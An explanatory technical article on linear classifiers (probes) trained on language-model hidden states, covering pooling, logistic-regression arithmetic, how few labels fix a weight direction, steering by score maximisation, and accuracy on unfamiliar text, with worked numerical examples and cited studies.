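# Classifiers trained on language-model hidden states: how they fare on unfamiliar text and when their score is maximised

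## What does a classifier on hidden states measure?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal numbers as input and predicts some property of whatever the network is processing. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the property might be the part of speech of a word, the truth of a sentence or the sentiment of a film review. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a paper on image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading at one place in the network without changing the network.

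Probes need little computing and often only a few dozen labelled examples, so people use them both to study models and to sort text. If a probe's score rises as text becomes more positive, people can also try to make text more positive by changing the text or the model to raise the score. The text often turns into nonsense instead. Even without such changes, the score can be misleading on text unlike the labelled examples.

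### From text to one vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to every token's vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, or in many papers its activation. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a 100-token review yields 3,200 hidden states.

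To classify a whole review, the classifier's builder picks a layer and reduces the tokens' hidden states at that layer to a single vector, a step called pooling. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state. In models that process text from left to right, this is the only hidden state that can draw on the entire text. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all the tokens.

Accuracy can depend on whether a classifier uses the average of the hidden states across all tokens (mean pooling) or only the last token's hidden state. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I'm happy because my name is XYZ", which is positive even though its final token is far from "happy". If the two halves were swapped, "happy" would come last. On IMDB film reviews, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the paper's best classifier on mean-pooled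 hidden states reached 94.0% accuracy and its best on last tokens reached 90.1%. But mean pooling isn't always better. In EleutherAI's *Attention probes*, it generally did better on one collection of datasets and last-token pooling did better on another.

A classifier that reads a single token can do as well as it does partly because models collect sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction in the hidden states that tracks sentiment and removed it while a model classified film reviews. The model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance, and nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas alone.

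### The score and the probability

Write h for the pooled hidden state. A linear classifier has one weight for each coordinate of h, collected in a vector w, and one further number b. It computes a score

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and turns the score into a probability that the property is present:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, a large positive score gives a probability near 1, and a large negative score gives a probability near 0. Solving for the score s in terms of the probability p gives s = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

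Training means finding w and b from labelled examples, with label y = 1 for a positive review and y = 0 for a negative one. The usual method, logistic regression, minimises the cross-entropy, which for one example is

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

The loss is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability falls to zero. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the total loss over all the examples, often with an added penalty on the length of w. The language model does not change. As Alain and Bengio note, the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

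Buckmann and Hill (2025) apply this method to Llama 2 7B in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper. They add a question about sentiment after each text and train the classifier on the 4,096 numbers from the model's final layer. With 100 labelled film reviews, the classifier averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 92% for GPT-4, a far larger model that answered the question directly.

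This example shows the arithmetic with invented numbers and three coordinates instead of 4,096. The review is "Slow but wonderful.", and training so far has produced w = (2, −0.5, 0.4) and b = −0.3.

| Vector | Hidden state h | Score s | Probability p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow" | (−1.0, 0.5, 0.2) | −2.47 | 0.08 |
| "but" | (−0.6, 0.1, 0.4) | −1.39 | 0.20 |
| "wonderful" | (2.0, 0.3, 0.6) | 3.79 | 0.98 |
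| "." (last token) | (1.2, 0.7, 0.8) | 2.07 | 0.89 |
| Mean of the four | (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The score for the mean is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.5. This equals the average of the four token scores, as it always does for a linear classifier. The same weights give the review a probability of 0.62 or 0.89 depending on the pooling, so a score can be interpreted only if the layer and pooling are known.

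Suppose a person has labelled this review positive and training uses the mean. The loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47. A training step reduces the loss by adding a multiple of (y − p)h to w and the same multiple of (y − p) to b. With a multiple of 1, the weights become roughly (2.15, −0.35, 0.59), b becomes 0.08, and the review's score rises from 0.50 to 1.09. A positive review that already had a probability of 0.99 would hardly have changed the weights.

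### What the examples leave open

The total loss has one term for each labelled example and none for any other hidden state, so training fixes the score only around the examples. Elsewhere, the score is whatever the formula gives. Suppose the first coordinate stayed between −3 and 3 in all the training reviews. The original weights still give the vector (50, 0, 0) a score of 99.7 and a probability that differs from 1 by less than one part in 10⁴³. This near-certainty comes from extending a linear function into a region with no labelled examples.

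The score also leaves out most of what a hidden state contains. It depends only on how far h extends along w, so a change at right angles to w does not affect it. For example, adding (1, 4, 0) to any vector in the toy case leaves the score unchanged. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of the same events in different tones and for different audiences, and subtracted the hidden states of each pair. The average differences pointed in nearly the same direction across tones and audiences. Yet in individual pairs that common direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference, depending on the model and the pooling. Some of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Du and colleagues took their direction from averages rather than from a trained classifier,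 but any single direction can sort reviews well and still leave out most of the difference between a positive review and its negative counterpart.

### Readable is not the same as used

High accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training examples shows that a simple formula can read the label from the hidden states. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) distinguishes probes from ordinary classifiers by their purpose. People who build ordinary classifiers mainly want accuracy in the real world, while a probe's accuracy is used to measure how easily the property can be decoded.

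A classifier's success at predicting a property from hidden states does not show that the language model uses that property. Alain and Bengio tested linear classifiers on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the classifiers' error fell from 8% to 2% as the input passed through the network's random layers. The central objection in Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), is that the classifier and the model are trained separately, so the classifier's success is no evidence of what drives the model. Belinkov cites an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which classifiers could learn to predict a linguistic property from the hidden states even though the property was of no use for the model's task.

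Testing whether a model uses a property requires intervening on its hidden states. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Elazar and colleagues, removes the property from the hidden states and measures how much worse the model performs. It found that properties which classifiers read accurately did not always matter much to the model. An earlier study by Giulianelli and colleagues suggested that grammatical number does matter, because changing hidden states along a classifier's gradient improved a model's verb agreement on sentences designed to test it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets three conditions for removal tests: the property must be present to begin with, removing it must hurt performance more than removing an equal amount of random information, and putting it back should restore most of the performance.

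Patching is the complementary test, in which the experimenter runs the model on one text, inserts part of a hidden state from another, and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Tigges and colleagues did this with pairs of positive and negative film-review phrases in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, exchanging only the component along a single direction. Using the direction from logistic regression flipped the model's output in 16.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction and 53.5% for a direction trained specifically to change the output. The model therefore makes some use of the information the classifier detects, but a direction chosen for its effect on the output flips it much more often than one chosen for separating the labels.

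### Reading, ranking and maximising

People use a classifier's score in three ways, which require very different things of it. The simplest is reading, where the classifier scores reviews and the score has no influence on them. If the reviews resemble the training examples, accuracy on held-out examples is a fair guide to how often the classifier will be wrong.

Ranking uses the score to choose between texts. For example, a model might write twenty reviews, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order matters, so b has no effect, and neither does the conversion into probabilities. But choosing the highest score favours extremes, including any review whose score is too high by mistake, and a larger pool contains more such mistakes. Every candidate is still a text that some ordinary process produced. Tigges and colleagues provide some evidence of how accurate scores are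 at the extremes of ordinary text. They took tokens from the top and bottom 0.1% of scores on a large collection of web pages and asked GPT-4 to label them. Its labels matched the sign of the score for 78 to 89% of the tokens, depending on how the researchers had found the direction. They made only a cursory human check of the labels, and they tested single words, not whole reviews.

Maximisation drops the pool altogether. Here the score decides what comes into existence, and a procedure keeps making changes for as long as the score goes up. It can change any of the following:

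- **The hidden state.** The score rises fastest in the direction of w itself. In the toy case, adding 2w to the mean vector gives (4.4, −0.6, 1.3) and lifts the score from 0.50 to 9.32. The first coordinate has already left the range of the training reviews, and nothing in the formula stops it from going further. When one makes such changes while the model runs, in order to alter what it writes, the method is called steering. Researchers have steered GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier, and the work behind OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) did something similar by overwriting a single unit.
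- **The text.** A search program swaps words in and out and keeps the changes that raise the score. The model computes every hidden state from actual tokens, so the search cannot reach arbitrary vectors, but the tokens need not form a sentence.
- **The weights of a model.** Training adjusts a model until the texts it writes score higher. If the classifier takes its input from the same model, training may also alter the hidden states that it reads, while w and b stay as they were.

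### When a high score is wrong

A high score does not prove that the property is present, so an independent judge has to check. Here, a hidden state or a text is *adversarial* if it scores high but the judge finds the property absent or the text meaningless. The judge may be a person or another model, as long as it does not rely on the score and had no part in the maximisation. The definition includes meaningless text because a string of praise words in no order may well sound positive. A hidden state is harder to judge because nobody can read 4,096 numbers, so the model has to continue from it and the judge assesses the resulting text.

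Sentiment is the usual test case because there are large sets of labelled film reviews, and most readers can tell at a glance whether a review is favourable and whether it makes sense. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard collection, has human labels for every phrase in 10,662 one-sentence reviews. Du and colleagues had one person check 80 of their text pairs without seeing the tone and audience labels, and the intended sentiment was judged intact in all of them. Even on such easy material, a model can differ from a human judge by several points. GPT-4o mini, a smaller commercial model given the same task, judged the sentiment intact in 97.5% of the pairs that varied in tone and 92.5% of those that varied in audience.

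## What can a few labelled examples settle?

Ten labelled film reviews can be enough to train a classifier that sorts new reviews with 85% accuracy, but they cannot determine the direction of a weight vector with 4,096 coordinates. Weight vectors that point in very different directions can sort the same reviews almost equally well, so high accuracy on ordinary text is weak evidence that the classifier has found the right direction.

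### Accuracy from tens of labels

A well-known early case is the sentiment neuron. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. This older design reads text in order and carries forward a single vector, which here had 4,096 numbers, or units. They then trained a logistic regression on the network's vector at the end of each sentence in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With all 6,920 labelled training sentences, the classifier reached 91.8% accuracy. The previous best was 90.2%, from an ensemble of 30 models.

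OpenAI also trained the classifier on smaller sets of labels and averaged the results over 100 runs. It reported that 11 labels were enough to match an earlier convolutional network and 232 to match the best ensemble, although both of those models had been trained on all 6,920. The classifier needed few labels because the network had already learned to track sentiment from unlabelled reviews.

The type of penalty also helped. Radford and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute values of the weights (an L1 penalty), which drives most weights to exactly zero. From the remaining weights, they identified one unit that tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that unit classified IMDB reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. On Yelp business reviews, accuracy levelled off after about ten labels, and ten thousand times as many added little more than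 one percentage point.

Buckmann and Hill tested few-label classifiers more broadly, on 17 tasks with Llama 2 7B. For each task they held back a fifth of the examples for testing, drew training sets of different sizes from the rest, and repeated the draw 50 times. The table gives average accuracy for some of the tasks. GPT-4 had no labelled examples.

| Task | 10 labels | 30 labels | 100 labels | 400 labels | GPT-4 |
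|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 85% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Spam | 69% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 92% |
| Hateful tweets | 59% | 63% | 68% | 72% | 69% |
| Central-bank statements (3 classes) | 46% | 53% | 58% | 63% | 67% |
| Mean of all 17 tasks | 69% | 75% | 80% | 83% | 77% |

Film reviews are an easy case, and the other tasks gained much more from extra labels. Adding the task question to each text also helped. In the two datasets where Buckmann and Hill varied the wording, prompts with little or no instruction lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points when the training set was small. Their classifier used an L2 penalty (on the squared length of w), whose strength hardly affected accuracy. An L1 penalty generally did worse on small samples but often caught up with more labels, sometimes while using fewer than five of the 4,096 coordinates.

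Accuracy levels off similarly for properties other than sentiment. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained classifiers on six models to predict when a model needs an external tool. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Across the models, AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 with 90 labels and from 0.89 to 0.96 with 900.

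Accuracy is also hard to measure precisely with only a few labels. Buckmann and Hill calculate that if a classifier gets 75% of 25 test examples right, the 95% confidence interval is 36 percentage points wide. With 250 test examples it is still 11 points wide. Someone with only 30 labels may have a good classifier but be unable to show it.

### Many weight vectors fit the same examples

Suppose there are 32 labelled reviews and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Requiring a linear classifier to give each review a particular score sets up 32 linear equations in 4,096 unknown weights. Unless the hidden states are linearly dependent, these equations have a solution for any choice of scores, including scores that match labels assigned by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the training reviews is therefore not evidence that the classifier will work on other reviews.

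The solution is also not unique. If w is one solution and v is any vector at right angles to all 32 hidden states, then w + v gives each training review the same score as w does. These vectors form a space of 4,096 − 32 = 4,064 dimensions.

With very small samples, a single coordinate can separate the classes by luck. Given n examples per class, a coordinate unrelated to the label will put all of one class above all of the other with probability 2(n!)²/(2n)!. Buckmann and Hill multiplied this by 4,096, the number of coordinates, and found that the expected number of such coordinates is greater than one for up to seven examples per class. For five per class, it is about 33.

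The penalty decides which of the many solutions training picks. Split w into two parts, u + v, where u is a weighted sum of the training hidden states and v is at right angles to all of them. The scores on the training examples depend only on u, but the squared length of w is |u|² + |v|². Any v other than zero increases the penalty without reducing the loss, so at the minimum v is zero. In other words, w lies in the span of the examples. For logistic regression with penalty (λ/2)|w|², setting the gradient to zero gives the weighted sum explicitly:

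w = (1/λ) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

This sum adds positive reviews and subtracts negative ones, with the most weight on the reviews that the classifier fits worst. Ordinary gradient training also keeps w in the span of the training examples' hidden states if the weights start at zero, because each step adds a multiple of (y − p)h to w.

The strength of the penalty determines where in the span w ends up. If λ is very large, all the weights stay small and every probability stays near one half. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the coefficients then all have the same size, and w points along the difference-in-means direction, which is the mean of the positive hidden states minus the mean of the negative ones.

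If λ is very small, w can grow long. Scaling up a w that separates the examples always reduces the cross-entropy, so without a penalty there would be no minimum. When w is long, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary, so the best direction is the maximum-margin direction, which keeps those examples as far from the boundary as possible. This is also the direction of the shortest w that gives every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most −1. The closest examples are then at a distance of 1/|w| from the boundary, so the shortest w gives the widest margin. This w also lies in the span, since adding v would lengthen it without changing any training score.

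None of these rules adds information about the 4,064 dimensions that the examples don't cover. Training sets the weights in those dimensions to zero, so any difference between positive and negative reviews there has no effect on the classifier's output.

### A worked example in 4,096 dimensions

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose the hidden states of positive reviews and those of negative reviews each form a spherical Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The vector δ from the centre of the negative cloud to the centre of the positive cloud has length |δ| = 10.

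Suppose a classifier is trained on 16 labelled examples per class. Its weight vector, D, is the mean of the positive hidden states minus the mean of the negative ones. If each coordinate has variance 1 within each class, the error in each mean has variance 1/16 per coordinate, so the error in D has variance 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. Over 4,096 coordinates, the expected squared length of the error in D is 4,096/8 = 512. In general, it is 4d/n for d dimensions and n labels split equally between the classes.

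In so many dimensions, a random error is almost at right angles to δ. By Pythagoras, the squared length of D is about 100 + 512 = 612, which makes D about 24.7 long. The cosine of the angle between D and the true direction is therefore

10 / 24.7 ≈ 0.40,

an angle of about 66 degrees. Sampling error accounts for 84% of the squared length of D.

The classifier is still very accurate. The two centres are 10 × 0.404 = 4.04 apart along D, so each is 2.02 from a threshold midway between them. New reviews are normally distributed along D with a standard deviation of 1, as they are in every direction, so 97.8% of them fall on the correct side of the threshold. Estimating the threshold from the same 32 labels lowers this accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

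The error does so little damage because it points in a direction along which positive and negative reviews do not differ. It adds random variation to a new review's score but does not consistently shift it towards the wrong class. The error does much more harm when a procedure moves a hidden state along D to raise the score, because most of that movement is in the direction of the error.

The following table repeats the calculation for other numbers of labels, with the threshold midway between the true centres.

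| Labels in total | Expected squared error | Length of D | Cosine with δ | Mistakes per million new reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 46.3 | 0.22 | 140,000 |
| 32 | 512 | 24.7 | 0.40 | 22,000 |
| 100 | 164 | 16.2 | 0.62 | 1,000 |
| 320 | 51 | 12.3 | 0.81 | 24 |
| 3,200 | 5 | 10.3 | 0.975 | 0.5 |

Increasing the number of labels from 100 to 3,200 raises accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point but reduces the angle from 52 degrees to 13. A test on a few hundred held-out reviews would probably not detect any difference between the two classifiers.

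Using another training method on the same 32 labels would hardly help. Logistic regression and maximum-margin training also build w from differences between the examples, and even the best combination of those differences has a cosine of only about 0.41 with δ. If two people each labelled a different set of 32 reviews, the cosine between their directions would be about 100/612 = 0.16, yet both classifiers would be about 98% accurate.

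### When the cloud is not a sphere

Real hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others. Buckmann and Hill measured this with principal component analysis, which finds directions at right angles to each other and ranks them by variance. The first ten of 4,096 components held 58 to 79% of the variance, depending on the dataset, when the task question was added to each text, and 24 to 50% when it was not. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.3 70B's hidden states for true and false statements. Each state has 8,192 numbers, but they put the effective number of dimensions below 100.

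For clouds of any shape, the expected squared error of D is 4T/n, where T is the variance within a class, summed over all directions. In the spherical example, T equals d. The accuracy of the direction therefore depends on how large T is compared with the squared distance between the centres, and an uneven cloud can be better or worse than a sphere.

Suppose the standard deviation is still 1 in 100 directions but close to zero in all the others. With the same 32 labels, the squared error falls from 512 to 12.5 and the cosine rises to 0.94. If instead the total variance stays at 4,096 but is confined to 100 directions, including the one that separates the classes, the cosine stays near 0.40. But the standard deviation of the scores rises from 1 to 6.4, and accuracy drops to about 62%.

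Buckmann and Hill's results suggest that the uneven shape helps their classifiers. When they rescaled the principal components to have equal variance, which makes the cloud spherical, accuracy fell sooner and more steeply as they added components. Their explanation is that most components vary little and have little to do with the label. An L2 penalty discourages a classifier trained on the original hidden states from relying on accidental correlations in those components, and rescaling weakens that effect.

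An uneven cloud also makes the ordinary cosine harder to interpret. Two weight vectors may differ greatly in directions where hidden states barely vary, and still give almost the same scores to every real text. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁·Σw₂ / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two classifiers' scores over the test texts. In the experiments, it accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a classifier trained on one kind of statement worked on another kind, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine is clearly the better measure for predicting behaviour on real text. The ordinary cosine still matters for anything that moves hidden states along w, because the move may take them outside the directions in which real text varies.

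Even with extra labels, more than one direction can work well. Ying and colleagues trained a classifier on all their kinds of statements together, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each classified every kind of statement with high accuracy.

### How much the direction moves between samples

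Nobody knows the true direction in a real model, but researchers can train classifiers on different samples and compare the results. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained ten classifiers for toxic text on Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google, each with a different 500 examples from the same dataset. The average cosine between their weight vectors was 0.25, and no pair was far above 0.33. If each vector is a shared part plus an independent error, and the errors are all the same size, as in the worked example, a cosine of 0.25 between two vectors means a cosine of only about 0.5 between each vector and the shared part.

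The differences between the vectors must come from the training samples, because logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one minimum for any given training set. This rules out Wehner and Fritz's suggestion that training may also have settled in different local minima. They compared the vectors with the ordinary cosine, so the classifiers' scores on real text may agree much more closely than one would expect from a cosine of 0.25.

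Difference-in-means directions can be far more stable when the examples come in matched pairs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used hidden states from Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. Each pair contained the same question twice, once with an answer that matched the behaviour and once with an answer that did not. Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets at each of several sizes and compared the direction from each subset with the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150.

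These cosines are somewhat too high, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference and share some of its error. If the pairs are independent, a measured cosine of 0.90 with 100 pairs corresponds to about 0.87 with the direction that unlimited pairs would give. The spherical example would give only 0.74 with the same number of hidden states (200). Pairing is a likely reason for the difference, since subtracting one member of a pair from the other cancels much of the question's contribution. Among Braun's datasets, the direction settled with the fewest pairs where the individual differences already pointed the same way.

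Sampling error also makes D too long. In the worked example, D has a length of 24.7 with 32 labels and 10.3 with 3,200, although the centres are always 10 apart. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that in real hidden states, the raw difference between the means also shrank as the number of examples grew, yet steering with it worked better. A large difference between class means is therefore not a sign of a good direction with only a few examples.

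Two methods can be equally accurate and find different directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) used the difference in means from fifty labelled examples to pick correct answers and came within 2.1 percentage points of a logistic regression also trained on fifty. The paper concludes that the mean captures all the useful signal in those examples. The result supports using the simpler method to choose answers, but in thousands of dimensions the two directions could be far apart.

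Classifiers trained on different small sets of labelled examples can respond to fairly similar features of ordinary sentences. Buckmann and Hill deleted words one at a time from financial sentences and recorded how the classifier's score changed. The most important words were largely the same for classifiers trained on different sets of 30 examples. For this test, however, Buckmann and Hill had reduced the hidden states to their first ten principal components, which removed most of the directions in which the weights could have varied.

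### The choice of comparison examples

Every direction discussed so far depends on two sets of examples, and in some applications the second set is rather arbitrary. A concept activation vector, for example, is a direction that separates a network's hidden states for examples of a concept, such as images of stripes, from those for other examples, which may be random images or even noise.

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat this direction as a random quantity, because it depends on which examples someone happened to draw. For the difference in means, they show that its average is μ₂ − μ₁, the difference between the true class means, and that its covariance is

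Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂,

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the two classes and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples. This holds for any sample size. Summing the variances in the spherical example gives 4,096/16 + 4,096/16 = 512, the squared error found above.

Schnoor and colleagues also show that methods which look different can give the same direction. One recent method takes the vector from the mean of all the examples to the mean of the concept examples. When the classes are the same size, this vector is half the difference in means. Ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty, gives nearly the same direction when the penalty is large. The team used the means and covariances to predict these classifiers' error rates. The predictions closely matched results from simulated data, an image network and a small time-series network, but the team did not test language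 models.

More examples shrink the covariance of the estimated direction but leave its average at μ₂ − μ₁, and the user's choice of non-concept examples determines μ₁. Suppose someone compares positive film reviews with encyclopaedia articles instead of negative reviews. The resulting direction is the sum of two differences, one between positive and negative reviews and the other between negative reviews and encyclopaedia articles. If both differences have length 10 and are at right angles, the direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with sentiment, however many labels there are. The classifier would still separate its two training sets better than if it had been trained with negative reviews, because their centres are 14 apart instead of 10.

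Schnoor and colleagues examined how such freedom could affect a score that is often computed from these vectors to measure how much a concept contributes to a network's decisions. The score is the share of a class's images, such as all the zebras, for which moving the hidden state slightly along the vector raises the network's output for that class. In experiments on an image network, they optimised the vector to push these scores up or down for selected classes. This is a worst case, so it does not show how far an ordinary choice of comparison images would shift the scores. The original version of the method repeats the calculation with different random examples. The equivalent check for sentiment would be to train against several kinds of non-positive text and see whether the directions agree.

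## How do these classifiers fare on unfamiliar text?

A classifier trained on film reviews may have to score tweets, kitchenware reviews, or prompts thousands of times longer than any review. Sometimes it classifies them as accurately as film reviews, and sometimes no better than chance, even though nobody has tried to raise its score. Unfamiliar text can be about a new subject, have a new format or length, lack a cue that went with the label in training, or be harder to judge. These changes affect the score in different ways, and a remedy for one can worsen the effect of another.

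### New subject matter

A standard test is to train a classifier on reviews of one type of product and test it on reviews of another. Blitzer and colleagues introduced the dataset in 2007, with 2,000 labelled Amazon reviews each of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, which gives twelve combinations of training and test categories. *Weakly-Supervised Deep Learning for Domain Invariant Sentiment Classification* (2019) found that the language models BERT and ELMo beat earlier methods within a single domain but consistently failed across domains. *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023) reported more favourable results for BERT. Its method for making models less sensitive to the domain helped BERT less than it helped a network trained from scratch, which the paper attributes to what BERT had already learned in pretraining.

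Many results for classifiers trained on hidden states don't measure how they perform on unfamiliar text. Di Palma and colleagues, for example, used three datasets of positive and negative text, all of them film reviews, so their classifiers' high accuracy doesn't show how well they would do on other subjects.

A new subject can shift every score by the same amount. Text about kettles has different hidden states from text about films, whatever the writer's opinion. If the difference is the same vector Δ for every review, it adds w·Δ to every score. The reviews stay in the same order, but the threshold is now in the wrong place. In the earlier example with 32 labels, the centres of the two classes were 2.02 standard deviations from the threshold and accuracy was about 98%. If every score rises by 2.02 standard deviations, half the negative reviews land on the wrong side and accuracy drops to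 75%, although AUROC is still 0.998. A few labelled reviews on the new subject would be enough to reset the threshold.

The other, more serious possibility is that the vector from the negative centre to the positive centre changes from δ to some other vector δ′. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a kettle. After this change, the gap between the average scores of the two classes is w·δ′, and if δ′ points largely away from w, no threshold will separate the classes.

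In a recent test, sentiment classifiers lost no accuracy when applied to a new subject. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They trained each classifier on 14,186 examples, either tweets or sentences from film reviews, and then tested it unchanged on 20,000 Amazon reviews. The classifiers had only nine inputs. One was the model's own prediction, measured as the log-probability of the answer "positive" minus that of "negative". The other eight measured how far the mean-pooled hidden state extended along directions for emotions such as joy and anger. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points these eight inputs added to a classifier that used only the model's prediction.

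| Training text and model | Accuracy on the same kind of text | Accuracy on Amazon reviews | Gain from emotion inputs, same kind of text | Gain from emotion inputs, Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 0.5B | 90.2% | 93.6% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Film reviews, 3B | 91.4% | 95.9% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Tweets, 0.5B | 92.1% | 92.7% | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| Tweets, 3B | 94.0% | 95.5% | 1.6 | −0.3 |

Accuracy rose because the Amazon reviews were easier. The models alone got 92 to 95% of them right, compared with 81 to 90% of the film-review sentences and tweets. On these reviews, the classifiers trained on tweets lost most or all of the advantage they had gained from the hidden states. The experiment is therefore a success for sentiment classification, but weaker evidence for classifiers that rely on thousands of hidden-state coordinates.

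Moving from film reviews to tweets can make even confident predictions unreliable. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, joined the last-token and mean-pooled hidden states of Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, and trained a small network on them with film reviews. When this classifier gave its answer a probability of at least 0.95, it was right 99% of the time on new film reviews and 85% of the time on tweets. It was that confident about roughly 84% of the reviews and only a tenth of the tweets, so its confidence fell, but not by enough. On negative tweets, just 57% of its confident answers were right. The tweets were much shorter than the reviews as well as different in subject, and the prompt introduced each one to the model as a film review. Schmaltz's own method, which also takes into account how close a text is to correctly classified training examples,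 rejected nearly all the tweets as too uncertain to label.

A direction found using very artificial text can also work on natural text. Tigges and colleagues found their sentiment directions using a single template, "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filled from a pool of 85 adjectives and 8 verbs. Yet these directions' extreme scores on web pages mostly agreed with GPT-4's labels.

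*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise one type of ungrammatical sentence and tested them on other types. Most of the classifiers that worked on their own type also worked on others. Accuracy was still higher on the familiar type, by an average of 14% when the classifiers used the critical region of the sentence and 7% when they used the final region. The signal of grammaticality was more general at the end of the sentence.

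### A cue that stops working

The last words of a review usually express the same sentiment as the rest, so a classifier can do well in training by relying mostly on the ending. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, using the recurrent network that contains the sentiment neuron. They trained one classifier on the network's final state and another on the mean of its states over the whole review. They then added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test review, whatever its label.

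| Test reviews | Final state | Mean of all states |
|---|---|---|
| Treebank sentences, unchanged | 91.8% | 88.0% |
| With "Wonderful" added | 52.2% | 89.1% |
| With "Terrible" added | 72.2% | 89.0% |
| IMDB reviews, unchanged | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| With one positive word added | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| With ten positive words added | 50.3% | 89.7% |
| With ten negative words added | 53.2% | 92.7% |

Adding one word to the short reviews brought the final-state classifier's accuracy close to chance. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, it took ten words. A third classifier, trained on both vectors joined together, was hardly any more robust, with 53.9% accuracy on the short reviews when "Wonderful" was added. It had done exactly as well as the final-state classifier on unchanged short reviews, so the ordinary test results did not show this weakness.

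The mean held up because each added word contributes only one of the many scores being averaged. Suppose a negative review has 20 tokens with an average score of −1, and someone adds a word to the end with a score of 3.79, the score of "wonderful" in the toy example. In a model that reads from left to right, the earlier hidden states do not change, so the new average is (−20 + 3.79)/21 = −0.77, and the review still counts as negative. A classifier that reads only the last token would give a score of 3.79. Ten such words would raise the average to 0.60 and change the label, but in a 200-token review with the same average, they would raise it only to −0.77.

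Misleading endings are one case of a general problem. Suppose that sentiment separates the positive and negative training reviews by a vector a of length 6, and that some cue, such as a star rating quoted in the text, separates them by a vector c of length 8 at right angles to a. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 1 in every direction. The difference in means is then a + c, which has length 10. A classifier that uses this direction makes fewer than one mistake per million on reviews like those in the training set, but its accuracy is 96% on reviews without the cue and 8% on reviews where the cue points the wrong way. A classifier that used a alone would be 99.9% accurate in all three cases, yet the two classifiers would have almost the same accuracy on familiar reviews.

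A penalty on the length of w makes the problem worse when the cue separates the classes widely. The centres are 8 apart along c and 6 apart along a, so a shorter weight vector along c produces the same difference in score. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also attributes the problem to the large number of dimensions in hidden states, which lets a classifier find many accidental correlations.

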